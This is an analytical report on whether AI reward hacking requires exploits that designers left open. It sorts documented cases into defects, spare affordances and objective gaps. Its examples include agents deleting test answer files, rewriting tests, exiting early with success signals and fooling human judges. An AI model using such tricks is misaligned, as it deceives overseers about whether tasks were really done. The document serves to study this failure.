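# Does observed reward hacking depend on exploits that environment designers left exposed?

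## What would it mean for reward hacking to depend on an exposed exploit?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on the measure used to train or test it without achieving what people wanted that measure to track. It is also called "specification gaming", and many evaluators call it "cheating". The best-known examples come from games and simulators. In one, a boat circled a lagoon hitting targets instead of finishing its race. In another, a simulated walker hooked its legs together and slid. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues counted around 60 such cases in *Specification gaming* (2020), and language models that write and run code have since produced many more.

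A sceptic could see these cases as only a list of badly built tests, in which someone left a glitch in the physics or an answer file in the folder and the training process ran into it. On that view, the cases show a lot about environment design and very little about AI systems. To check this view against the cases, we first need to define "depend on an exploit".

### The parts of a task

An agent is a system that takes actions, such as a game-playing program, a robot's controller or a language model with a command line. The environment is whatever those actions affect, and the action space is the set of actions available to the agent. An affordance is anything the environment lets the agent do or reach, such as a button, a file, a tool or a network connection. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives email as an example. A system may be capable of corresponding with people but cannot do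 so without the infrastructure to send messages.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a number called the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaning robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. Over many attempts, the robot learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each situation, that collects as much reward as possible. The true objective is what its owners want, a clean house. The designers can't write that objective directly into a training program, so they use a proxy they can compute, such as the amount of clutter in view. A robot that pushes everything under the table does very well on this proxy without making the house any cleaner.

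The grader is the program, model or person that assigns the score. Training and evaluation both usually take place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Training uses the score to change the agent, while evaluation uses it only to measure the agent.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the mismatch between proxy and true objective into a formal definition. Write J_proxy(π) for the total proxy reward that a policy π can expect to collect, and J_true(π) for the total true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

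J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, which is what the room is worth to the owners, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns 1 on both rewards, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2, so the worse job scores higher on the proxy.

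The definition is relative to an environment and a set of policies the agent might follow. If the robot can only clean everything or clean nothing, the same pair of rewards no longer conflicts. So even in the formal version, whether an agent can hack depends partly on what it is able to do.

### How usage differs

Authors use "reward hacking" to mean different things. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two phenomena. In "misspecified-reward exploitation", training reinforces behaviour that the developers would have preferred not to reward. In "task gaming", a model cheats on a task described in its instructions. The two often coincide, as when a model learns to overwrite tests because training rewarded it for doing so. But either can occur without the other. A model may learn to flatter because training rewarded flattery, with no stated task to cheat on, or it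 may cheat on a task although training never reinforced cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using "reward hacking" for exploits learned in training and "deployment-time specification gaming" for what a model does in use. The sceptic's doubt applies to both phenomena, and this report counts both as reward hacking.

Evaluators also disagree about whether a model has to break a rule to count as cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its builders implemented it. NIST, the US standards institute that publishes the center's research, says on a companion page that the evaluator's intent decides what counts, regardless of what the prompt forbade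 or what the model understood. Britain's AI Security Institute uses a stricter test in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which requires an action to fall outside the task's scope or break an explicit rule. A shortcut within scope that nobody thought to forbid could therefore count as cheating under the American definition but not the British one.

Not every surprising solution is a hack. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking test in which the company's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. The model failed the test as written but came up with a better solution for the user, so the proxy penalized a good solution rather than rewarding a bad one.

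### Two readings of the sceptic's claim

The claim is about as old as the modern literature on reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) considers the view that instances of reward hacking have little in common and that bad objectives reflect "failures in competence by individual designers", but argues that the failures have general causes. One is that agents see only part of the world, so a reward often has to rest on a partial measure. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn the reward by closing its eyes.

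Ten years later, the same claim is made about language models. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay from July 2026, says "Everyone knows leaky RL [reinforcement learning] environments cause reward hacking." Its author bets that a small team with a fair sample of the training environments could explain most of the misbehaviour within a month or two. The essay also calls it puzzling that hacking persists while the share of leaky environments is probably falling.

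On one reading, the claim is trivially true, because an agent can only take actions that its environment permits, so every hack must have used something available. No case could count against the claim on this reading. It also doesn't show that the designers were careless, since a burglar can enter a shop through a front door that was properly open to customers.

The substantive reading is that every documented hack used a mistake that the designers could have removed while leaving the task intact. One well-documented hack that needed no such mistake would refute this. The weaker claim that most documented hacks used such a mistake can be refuted only by counting cases.

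The claim's meaning then depends largely on what counts as a "mistake". If any reward that an agent manages to exploit counts as mistaken because a better one exists in principle, the substantive reading becomes the trivial one. For example, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls one large class of hacks "in principle solvable" by improving the model that assigns the reward, but describes whether anyone can do so in practice as arguably one of the biggest open questions about the approach. The claim is informative only if a removable mistake means one that designers who knew of it could remove without spoiling the task.

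The sceptic may be right that a hack needed a mistake but wrong to infer that better designers would have avoided it. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* cites FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians had reviewed each problem, yet Epoch, the research group behind the set, found errors in about a third of the official solutions. A system in training could have scored on the problems with wrong solutions only by getting round the grader. These mistakes were removable in the sceptic's sense, but careful people made them. Dharna and colleagues report that most experienced developers now expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions.

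### Four kinds of opening

An opening is any feature of the environment or the grader that lets an agent score without doing the task. Several classifications of hacks already exist. Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, and call the boundary fuzzy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts hacks by where the exploitation takes place, from surface features such as the length of an answer to the tools, logs and tests around an agent. Both are useful for finding a fault, but the sceptic's claim depends on how hard the fault would be to remove. This reference therefore uses its own classification, which sorts openings by that difficulty into the four kinds below.

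The closure test is whether the hacking would stop or move elsewhere if the designers removed the exploitable feature and the task stayed solvable.

An invented coding task illustrates these kinds. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), real coding tasks start from a public code repository at some past date. The agent gets a description of a bug and is rewarded for passing hidden tests, which fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Passing these tests is only an approximate measure of whether the fix is correct.

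In the invented task, a small library has a function that should return the median of a list of numbers but fails on lists of even length. The agent has a copy of the library, a command line and a file of ten visible tests. When the agent has finished, the grader takes the function out of the sandbox and runs it on 100 lists, worth one point each. Ten come from a locked copy of the visible tests, and the grader generates the other ninety during grading. As far as its designers know, this version of the task has no exploit. The variants that follow change one thing at a time.

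A **defect** is an opening that exists because software or simulated physics does not work as its makers intended. For example, the grader might be meant to count a missing result as a failure, but a coding error makes it count as a pass. A function that immediately ends the program with a success signal would then get all 100 points. (*Coding or Cheating?* lists exiting early with a success status among known tricks.) Fixing this defect takes one line of code and does not lower the scores of honest solutions.

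**Spare affordance.** In the next version, the designers keep all the tests, including the script that generates the ninety new lists, in a writable folder inside the sandbox, and the grader runs from there. The file system works as built, but an agent can rewrite the expected answers to match whatever the broken function returns. Write access to the tests is spare because nobody needs it to fix a median, so the designers can remove it without harming honest work.

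The sceptic's case is strongest for these two kinds. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, describes models "exploiting bugs in our scoring code or subverting the task setup". The bugs are defects, and much of the subverting could need only a spare affordance.

A **necessary affordance** is an opening that designers cannot remove without making the intended task impossible. For example, suppose the library's owners decide that an empty list should return a blank instead of an error, and the agent has to rewrite the ten visible tests to match. The grader runs whatever versions the agent submits, so the agent could earn ten points with tests that check nothing. Locking the test file would prevent this, but the agent could no longer do the task. *The Loss of Control Playbook* points out that designers can still narrow such an opening by limiting permissions.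 They can also have a person read the new tests. The agent still has access to the tests, though, so the score is only as reliable as the check on how the agent used that access.

In an **objective gap**, the reward itself ranks some unwanted behaviour above the wanted one, even when everything works as built. Suppose the sandbox is put back as it was and only the scoring changes. Ten of the hundred lists are now very long, and the grader adds a bonus of up to 30 points for speed. A correct function works through the long lists slowly and earns 100 + 5 = 105. A function that returns zero for any long list gets 90 right, takes the full bonus and earns 120. The sandbox has no hole to close, so the designers have to rewrite the reward, and the new one will also be a proxy.

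The sceptic can make a prediction about the closure test. If a hack needed only a defect or an unnecessary affordance, the agent should either do the task or fail honestly after the repair. If the agent finds a different exploit instead, as agents in a StarCraft experiment did when the researchers patched the first one, the repaired feature was only the easiest one to exploit. The sceptic can reply that the designers should close each new exploit too. That reply is fair as long as each one can be removed, but it fails when the agent exploits an affordance that the task needs, or a reward that scores the wrong behaviour higher.

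Real cases are harder to sort than invented ones because whether an affordance is spare depends on the task and on what the designers wanted. Web access is spare for fixing a median function but necessary for researching a market. Or suppose the sandbox still holds the repository's later history, including the real fix, and the agent copies that fix. This satisfies a designer who only wanted a working library, but an evaluator learns nothing from it about the agent's skill at repairing code. Hamin and Edelman count copying the fix in such an evaluation as cheating and call it solution contamination.

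In broader tasks, more exploits probably rely on affordances that the task requires. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) points out that real agents work with many tools, files and resources, and that their instructions never list everything they may or may not do.

### The simulator objection and DeepMind's reply

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind considered an objection to their own collection of examples, that an agent exploiting a simulator bug may seem amusing but irrelevant to real-world deployment, "where there are no simulator bugs". They replied that the bug is a symptom of an underlying failure of abstraction. Designers describe a task in simplified terms, some of the simplifications are false, and the agent exploits the false ones. The sliding walker exploited a false assumption about simulated physics. Similarly, the designers of a system that optimises road traffic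 might assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a sufficiently clever agent might find one. Designers seldom write such assumptions down because they never thought of the details, and more complex tasks have more details to miss.

This refutes the idea that openings exist only in simulators, since real infrastructure has bugs too. It is much weaker against the substantive reading. The hole in the routing software is itself a defect, so a sceptic can accept everything said about abstraction and still answer that somebody should patch the software.

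Krakovna and colleagues make a second, broader argument in the same post. Task designers commonly assume that an agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. The post accepts this assumption for an agent in a sandboxed simulator but rejects it for one acting in the world, where the agent could affect the computer that holds the reward function or the preferences of its users. For example, a traffic system could satisfy drivers by giving good directions, but it could satisfy them equally well by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. The nudging exploits no bug, and designers could not remove the system's influence over where people drive because it needs that influence to direct traffic. The example was hypothetical in 2020, but it shows what a counterexample to the sceptic's view would have to look like.

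### Three factors in a rate

Suppose the sceptic is right about a given case and the hack did need a removable mistake. It still would not follow that the case is uninformative about the agent, since another agent might have met the same mistake and left it alone. A simple decomposition, again this reference's own device, keeps the two matters apart:

rate of hacking = chance that an opening is present × chance that the agent finds it, if present × chance that the agent uses it, once found.

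The sceptic's claim concerns the first factor. The third is the agent's propensity, how often it uses an opening it has found. If a model meets an opening in 20% of its tasks, finds half of those openings and uses 30% of the ones it finds, it hacks in 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3% of tasks. Either of two changes would cut this to 0.3%. Its developers could harden the sandbox, removing or protecting openings while keeping the task the same, until only 2% of tasks have one. Or they could retrain the model until it uses only 3% of the openings it finds. In a new setting where every task has an opening and both versions still find half of them, the model from the hardened sandbox would hack in 15% of tasks and the retrained one in 1.5%.

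The factors depend on one another, and none is constant. Hardening removes the obvious openings first, so the ones that remain are harder to find. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that the chance of a viable hack grows with the complexity of the agent and its available strategies, so the first factor depends partly on the agent. A leaky training environment can also raise the third factor in other environments, if the model carries the habit over to them. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes this mechanism, which is a different kind of dependence from needing an opening at the moment of the hack.

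Measuring the factors separately takes some care. *CheatBench* (2026), a test that plants opportunities to cheat, distinguishes finding a lead to the answers from acting on it. AISI instead counts attempts to cheat. Every model it tested for cheating made an attempt at least some of the time, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI infers that training methods, and not raw capability alone, substantially shape the behaviour. The attempt rate is only a rough measure of propensity, because an attempt can include searching for an exploit as well as using one. A model that searches a secure sandbox and finds nothing adds to AISI's count, even though it never hacks successfully.

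## Which of the classic game and simulator cases needed a bug or an unneeded action?

Of ten well-documented cases from games and simulators, dating from 1994 to 2019, six needed a bug or an action that the task didn't require. In the other four, the software worked as built and the reward itself favoured the wrong behaviour. The effect of a repair is harder to establish, because in several cases nobody reported trying one.

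### Bugs in simulated physics and old games

Many of the early cases come from evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms generate candidate designs or programs, score each one with a fitness function, and build the next generation from altered copies of the best scorers. The fitness function serves the same purpose as the reward in reinforcement learning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of these experiments from the researchers who ran them.

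One account concerns Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and tried to get some of them to swim fast. His simulator used the Euler method, which advances time in small steps and treats each body part's velocity as constant within a step. The resulting error is negligible for slow movements but large for quick ones. For a weight swinging on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (hω)², where h is the step length and ω measures how fast the weight swings. Its energy grows by 0.01% per step if hω is 0.01, but by 9% if hω is 0.3. Sims's creatures gained energy from this error by twitching small body parts very quickly, which let them swim very fast.

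Creatures that Sims was evolving to jump found another fault, this time in the collision code, which threw them into the air when they knocked two of their own corners together in a certain way. After Sims patched both faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics, as the sceptic would predict. In NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train robots, the robots also exploited a little-known bug in the game engine. They learned a wiggle that carried them straight up walls they were supposed to walk around. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

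Patching helped less in William Punch's work with a group of physicists, which Lehman and colleagues also describe. Punch used an evolutionary algorithm to look for arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy, which was calculated with the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space, where the model wrongly gave a very low energy. After the physicists changed the model to rule this out, the algorithm found other arrangements that scored extremely well but broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Both exploits relied on defects in the model, so a sceptic can fairly say that the physicists should have kept patching, although even they, as experts on the model, could not say how many more patches it would need.

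The Atari game Q\*bert had a bug that went unnoticed for decades. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used a simple evolutionary algorithm to train neural networks on eight Atari games, with the game's score as the only measure. In Q\*bert, where the player hops between platforms, one agent completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink when the game should have moved on to the second level, and the agent collected close to a million points before time ran out. The previous best score was around 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues. They add that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

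The extraordinary scores depended on the defect. Nobody patched the game and retrained the agent to test this, but the trick often failed, and those failures provide a rough substitute. The same network, starting from slightly different conditions, got a low score in 22 of 30 test games. The best of three training runs averaged 263,242 points, which is about what eight scores near a million and 22 ordinary ones would produce. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

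Fixing it would not necessarily have made the agent play as intended. In a second solution that Chrabaszcz and colleagues found, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to complete the level. Instead, it repeatedly waits for an enemy to come close and jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows and dies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life by jumping but gets enough points for killing the enemy to earn the life back. Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, instead blame a known bug that stops the game from counting the lost life. If the first account is right, the game's rules themselves reward the behaviour, so this was an objective gap that no bug fix would have closed.

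The same algorithm also neglected the goal of Alien, and neither account mentions a bug there. The agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear, to collect the reward for eliminating each new one.

### Buttons, files and forces that the task could do without

The programmer Tom Murphy wrote a program that uses a person's play of a Nintendo game to work out what counts as winning, then searches for button presses that win as much as possible, without being given the rules. According to *Programmer creates lexicographic ordering code to play early Nintendo games* (2013), it relies on the tendency of numbers in the console's memory to grow when a player is doing well.

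The program played Super Mario Bros. tolerably and Tetris very badly. Placing a Tetris piece earns a few points immediately, so the program dropped pieces as fast as it could and never completed a line. It pressed pause just before the next piece would have ended the game, and left the game paused.

The pause was an unneeded action, but only once play had begun. The start button also pauses the game, and the program took its button presses from the human recording, in which the player had needed that button to get through the menus. Disabling it after the menus would not have hindered an honest player. There is no record of anyone trying this, but it would have left the program with no way to avoid losing. The program would still have stacked the pieces terribly, because that problem came from the measure.

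In Bubble Bobble, a game about dinosaurs that trap monsters in bubbles, the program used the pause more effectively. When it was in danger, it paused the game for about a thousand frames until its random search found a promising sequence of moves, then resumed and killed three monsters. Some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, probably kept rising during the pause, so waiting counted as modest progress.

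GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty computer programs, provides an early example of tampering with a test. Its fitness function normally counts the tests that a candidate program passes. In one set of experiments described by Lehman and colleagues, the function instead compared the candidate's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. The test then gave a perfect score to that candidate and to all the others, none of which worked. The hack required both permission to delete the files, which the candidates did not need, and a bug that made the test treat a missing file as a perfect match. Removing either one would have prevented the hack.

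Researchers also asked GenProg to fix a sorting program. They checked only that the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. When they limited the processor time a program could use, it produced programs that slept forever. Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs in all of these cases by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

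The hide-and-seek experiment is harder to classify. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents against each other. The hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and the hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move.

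The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to climb in using ramps, so the hiders began moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. Eventually the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" was possible because agents move by applying a force to themselves, and the environment let them do so even when they were not on the ground. If an agent grabs the box it is standing on, the force moves both.

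The force worked as the code specified, but the game didn't need to let agents use it on top of a box, so surfing relied on an unneeded action rather than a bug. It is less clear whether surfing was a hack, since the seekers did find the hiders. Baker and colleagues present it as one of six stages of increasingly sophisticated strategy, but later list it among the "unwanted behaviors" that better environments would prevent.

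Other tricks in the experiment were more clearly unwanted. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that hiders exploited the contact physics to get rid of the ramps altogether, and that seekers launched themselves upward by running at a ramp against a wall at the right angle. In rare cases hiders picked up a box and ran away with it endlessly, unless the designers penalized them for leaving the play area. The published environment does this with a reward of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote in its announcement that agents "quite often" exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways.

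The contest between the teams also shows how a closure test can mislead if training ends too soon. After roughly 110 million rounds of play, the hiders learned to lock the ramps, which removed the opening that the seekers had been using. The seekers did not start surfing until 380 million rounds. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the final stage, and if they had stopped training at 200 million rounds, they would have had good reason to think that the repair had worked.

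### Rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course, though most people take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than was possible by finishing the race in the normal way.

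This needed neither a bug nor an unneeded action. The game consists of steering and hitting targets, and the targets reappeared as its makers intended. Krakovna and colleagues later described the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is an extra reward that designers add to guide an agent towards a distant goal. But according to OpenAI's own account, the points were the game's score. The difference matters because a shaping reward would have been something the researchers added and could have left out. Instead, they assumed that a score made for human players would reflect the aim of winning the race.

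OpenAI suggests that a small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling, but does not report trying it. Removing the lagoon's targets would have been a poor fix, because the agent would still have earned nothing directly for finishing.

A shaping reward did cause the trouble in a much older case. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998) reports in a Danish physics magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, that the agent fell about 500 times before it got the hang of balancing when its only guidance was a penalty for falling.

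As the case is usually retold, an early version of the second stage rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and the agent rode in circles near the start. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and each metre of approach earns one point. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Each lap of a circle 60 metres across earns about 60 points on the half that approaches the goal and loses none on the other half. After 17 laps the agent has more than 1,000 points and can keep earning more.

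The usual remedy is to penalise moving away at the same rate. If d is the distance to the goal, each step then earns d(before) − d(after), and these terms add up to zero over a full lap, whatever the shape of the route. This is a simple example of potential-based shaping, in which the extra reward depends only on the change in some measure of the agent's position. Krakovna and colleagues warn that shaping rewards that lack this property can change which behaviour is best. The designers could therefore close the gap completely with one change to the formula.

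In the Lego case, the designers needed a shaping reward. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. So they added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for a finished stack. They counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, reasoning that the arm must then be holding it.

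Krakovna and colleagues explain that in one version the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, so the arm could collect it by flipping the brick over. This is an objective gap, because the simulator behaved as built and flipping did score better. The wrong reference point was also an obvious mistake, and a sceptic could easily call it removable.

Popov and colleagues did get the arm to stack in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. But the flipped brick was one of several surprises they met while designing the reward. With another version of the reward, the arm learned a grip unsuitable for stacking. With yet another, it did not stack because doing so would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

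They also found a way to do without the intermediate rewards. A reward for the finished stack was enough if they started training attempts at points along the path of a controller that could already do the task. This removes the exploits that the intermediate rewards made possible, but it first requires a working controller or a person who can demonstrate the task.

Changing the reward does not always end the hacking. Peter Krcah, whose work Lehman and colleagues describe, bred virtual creatures to jump and scored them on the greatest height that their centre of gravity reached. Most learned to jump, but some evolved into tall, motionless towers. He then measured how far the block that started closest to the ground rose above it, so that height alone would earn nothing. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better, again without jumping. They were long poles with heavy blocks on top,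 and they kicked off and toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole high. Every movement obeyed the simulated physics.

A similar repair did work for Sims. He had scored his land creatures on their average speed over the ground, and they evolved into tall, stiff shapes that gained speed by falling over. He stopped this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

These four cases refute the claim that reward hacking needs a bug or an unneeded action, but they are weaker evidence against the broader claim that it needs a removable mistake. A boat race has a finish line, and a simulator records the position of every block in a creature's body, so a designer who has seen the hack can usually write a better measure. Krcah's second attempt shows that the better measure may still be wrong, and the Lego experiment shows that the ideal one may be too hard to learn from, but neither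 shows that a good reward was impossible. None of the ten cases depended on an affordance that the task required, probably because these environments gave the agents little to do apart from the task.

### What the best-known list can show

Examples of this sort usually come from the collection kept by Krakovna and colleagues. It grew out of a 2018 post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which merged several existing lists and asked readers to send in missing examples. It was meant for "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

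Such a list can show that a kind of hack exists but not how common it is, because nobody counted the training runs in which nothing went wrong. It also leaves out the dull failures that researchers fixed quickly and never mentioned. People are more likely to submit a case that surprised them, such as a walker that slides along on tangled legs, than one caused by a badly weighted reward term.

This could make bugs look much more common than they are. If bugs caused 10 hacks in a hypothetical field and badly chosen rewards caused 40, and researchers submitted eight of the bug cases but only four of the others, bugs would account for two-thirds of the list but one-fifth of the hacks. The list could also overrepresent badly chosen rewards, because its compilers work on AI safety and are particularly interested in rewards that go wrong.

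Lehman and colleagues acknowledge the same limits in their own collection, a "greatest hits" of 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions. They also point out that scientific papers usually report only the final, successful experiment and leave out the failures before it. Their impression is that a mismatch between the intended measure and the actual one is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". That counts against the idea that most hacks come from bugs, but it is a judgement from experience, and they suggest surveying practitioners to find out how often such surprises occur. The six-to-four split among the ten cases below is no better as an estimate, because these cases are well known for being striking.

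| Case | What earned the reward | What the agent did | Opening | Closure test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming creatures | Fast swimming | Twitched to gain energy from calculation errors | Defect | Hacking stopped |
| Carbon structures | Low energy | Put every atom at one point | Defect | Moved to another flaw in the model |
| Q\*bert | Game score | Triggered a flood of points after level one | Defect | Not tried; scores were ordinary when the trick failed |
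| Tetris | Rising numbers in memory | Paused just before losing | Spare affordance | Not tried; would probably have lost |
| GenProg | Output matching stored answers | Deleted the answers | Spare affordance and defect | Hacking eventually stopped |
| Hide-and-seek | Seeing the hiders | Surfed on boxes | Spare affordance | Surfing replaced ramps after opponents locked them; no change to the movement code reported |
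| CoastRunners boat | Game score | Circled to hit the same targets | Objective gap | Not tried |
| Bicycle | Getting closer to the goal | Rode in circles | Objective gap | Charging for retreat removes the profit from circling |
| Lego brick | Height of the brick | Flipped it over | Objective gap | Arm learned to stack, after other reward failures |
| Jumping creatures | Height of the body, then of its lowest block | Grew tall, then toppled head first | Objective gap | Moved to a new trick |

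## Has reward hacking occurred with no simulator and no bug?

Reward hacking has occurred without either, in electronic circuits on a laboratory bench, a Lego robot and a chatbot that the public was using. The people who reported these cases did not trace them to a simulator or a bug. The cases refute the simplest form of the sceptic's claim. The more substantive form, that every hack used a mistake the designers could have removed, is harder to refute because it depends on what a repair would have required.

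### Circuits and robots

The best-documented physical case began as an attempt to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal. The signal was supposed to repeat 25,000 times a second (25 kHz), without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how Layzell connected ten transistors to a board of programmable switches and let an evolutionary algorithm choose the wiring. The algorithm tested every candidate as a real circuit.

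If a circuit's average frequency f was above 60 Hz, its fitness was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the strength of the output, k is a constant and f_target is 25 kHz. The values f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings spread over two milliseconds. A steady signal brings their ratio close to 1, and a signal at f_target maximizes the last bracketed term. At 60 Hz or below, only the strength of the output counted.

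Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator, but some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and jumped about in frequency. The circuits seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. Tracks on the printed circuit board acted as the aerial. The output voltage of many of these circuits rose when someone brought a hand close, which confirmed that they had the very high input resistance such a radio needs.

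Every component worked normally, and the formula had no term for the signal's source, so this was an objective gap. Layzell had foreseen a version of the problem and set the 60 Hz threshold to stop circuits from scoring with the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

Shielding the board would probably have blocked the radio waves, and a longer sampling period might have exposed the unstable signals, but Bird and Layzell don't report trying either. The reward for output strength was harder to remove. When Layzell rewarded only real oscillation in preliminary experiments, evolution could not get started, because transistors wired at random almost never oscillate. He therefore had to reward strong output of any kind, including noise, which allowed amplifiers to start evolving. Moving the work into a simulator would not have helped either. When the researchers simulated their evolved circuits, with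 all the stray capacitance they expected in the hardware, the circuits did not oscillate.

Other circuits depended on other equipment in the room. Some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because it gave the current a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby workbench was unplugged. These circuits produced the wanted behaviour, so they were fragile solutions rather than hacks. But they support Bird and Layzell's general point that simulators contain only the interactions somebody programmed into them. A physical circuit can respond to anything around it, so leaving the simulator gave the algorithm more to exploit, contrary to the objection that hacks are a product of simulators.

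The Lego robot is a simpler case. In *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew (2004) ran a learning algorithm on board a small robot. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the spreadsheet version of the collection kept by Krakovna and colleagues, the robot earned reward for staying on a marked path and could turn left, turn right or move forward. It could also move slowly backwards in a zigzag by alternating left and right turns, so it learned to go back and forth along the first straight stretch and never had to follow the curve.

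Unlike the ten game and simulator cases, this hack used actions that the task required. The robot had to turn to follow the path, so Vamplew could not remove the turns, although he might have changed how it made them. The obvious repair was to reward progress along the path, but the robot's sensors could not measure its position well enough, so he rewarded it for moving forward as well. The hack was therefore an objective gap that the designer could close, but only with another proxy. The evidence is fairly good, since Vamplew published the work and supplied the spreadsheet's entry.

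The story of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, is much less certain. A Twitter user called Custard Smingleigh described connecting a neural network to one and rewarding it for moving fast without triggering its bumpers. The robot reportedly began driving in reverse, since it had no rear bumper to register a collision. The spreadsheet's only original source is that tweet, which its compilers found through a Tumblr blog, and it links to no video or write-up. The story is plausible, because a Roomba designer writes in Nautilus' *Don't Fear the Robot* that the robot detects collisions through switches on its front bumper. But it is too poorly documented to be strong evidence.

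If the story is accurate, a rear bumper would have prevented this exploit. The robot still might not have learned to navigate, since it could also earn the full reward by circling quickly in the middle of an empty floor.

### People and reward models as judges

In these cases a formula or a sensor supplied the score. For many tasks nobody can write a suitable formula, so people judge the results instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed an influential method for this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on those predictions.

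Krakovna and colleagues recount that a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging it. This happened in a simulator, but the simulator worked correctly and drew the hand in the right place. The person mistook a hand in front of the object for a hand around it because a flat picture from one camera contains little information about depth.

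OpenAI's announcement of the method includes an animation of the case and reports that the researchers added thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth. After this repair, the agent still earned reward for whatever looked right to a person, although a sceptic can reasonably call the poor view a removable mistake.

A reward model can also be wrong when its training feedback was correct, because it has to generalise to behaviour that the people who trained it never saw. The spreadsheet contains several examples. In the Atari game Hero, a reward model built by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018 gave credit for shots that narrowly missed a spider, and the agent learned to exploit this. In a 2019 robotics experiment by Singh and colleagues, a program trained to recognise success wrongly classified a robot arm as having pushed an object onto its target, with complete certainty. The arm was moving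 in a peculiar way, unlike any of the failures in the training examples.

Krakovna and colleagues note that more human feedback can correct exploits of this kind. But people have to notice each exploit first, and the corrected reward model still has to extrapolate when the agent tries something new.

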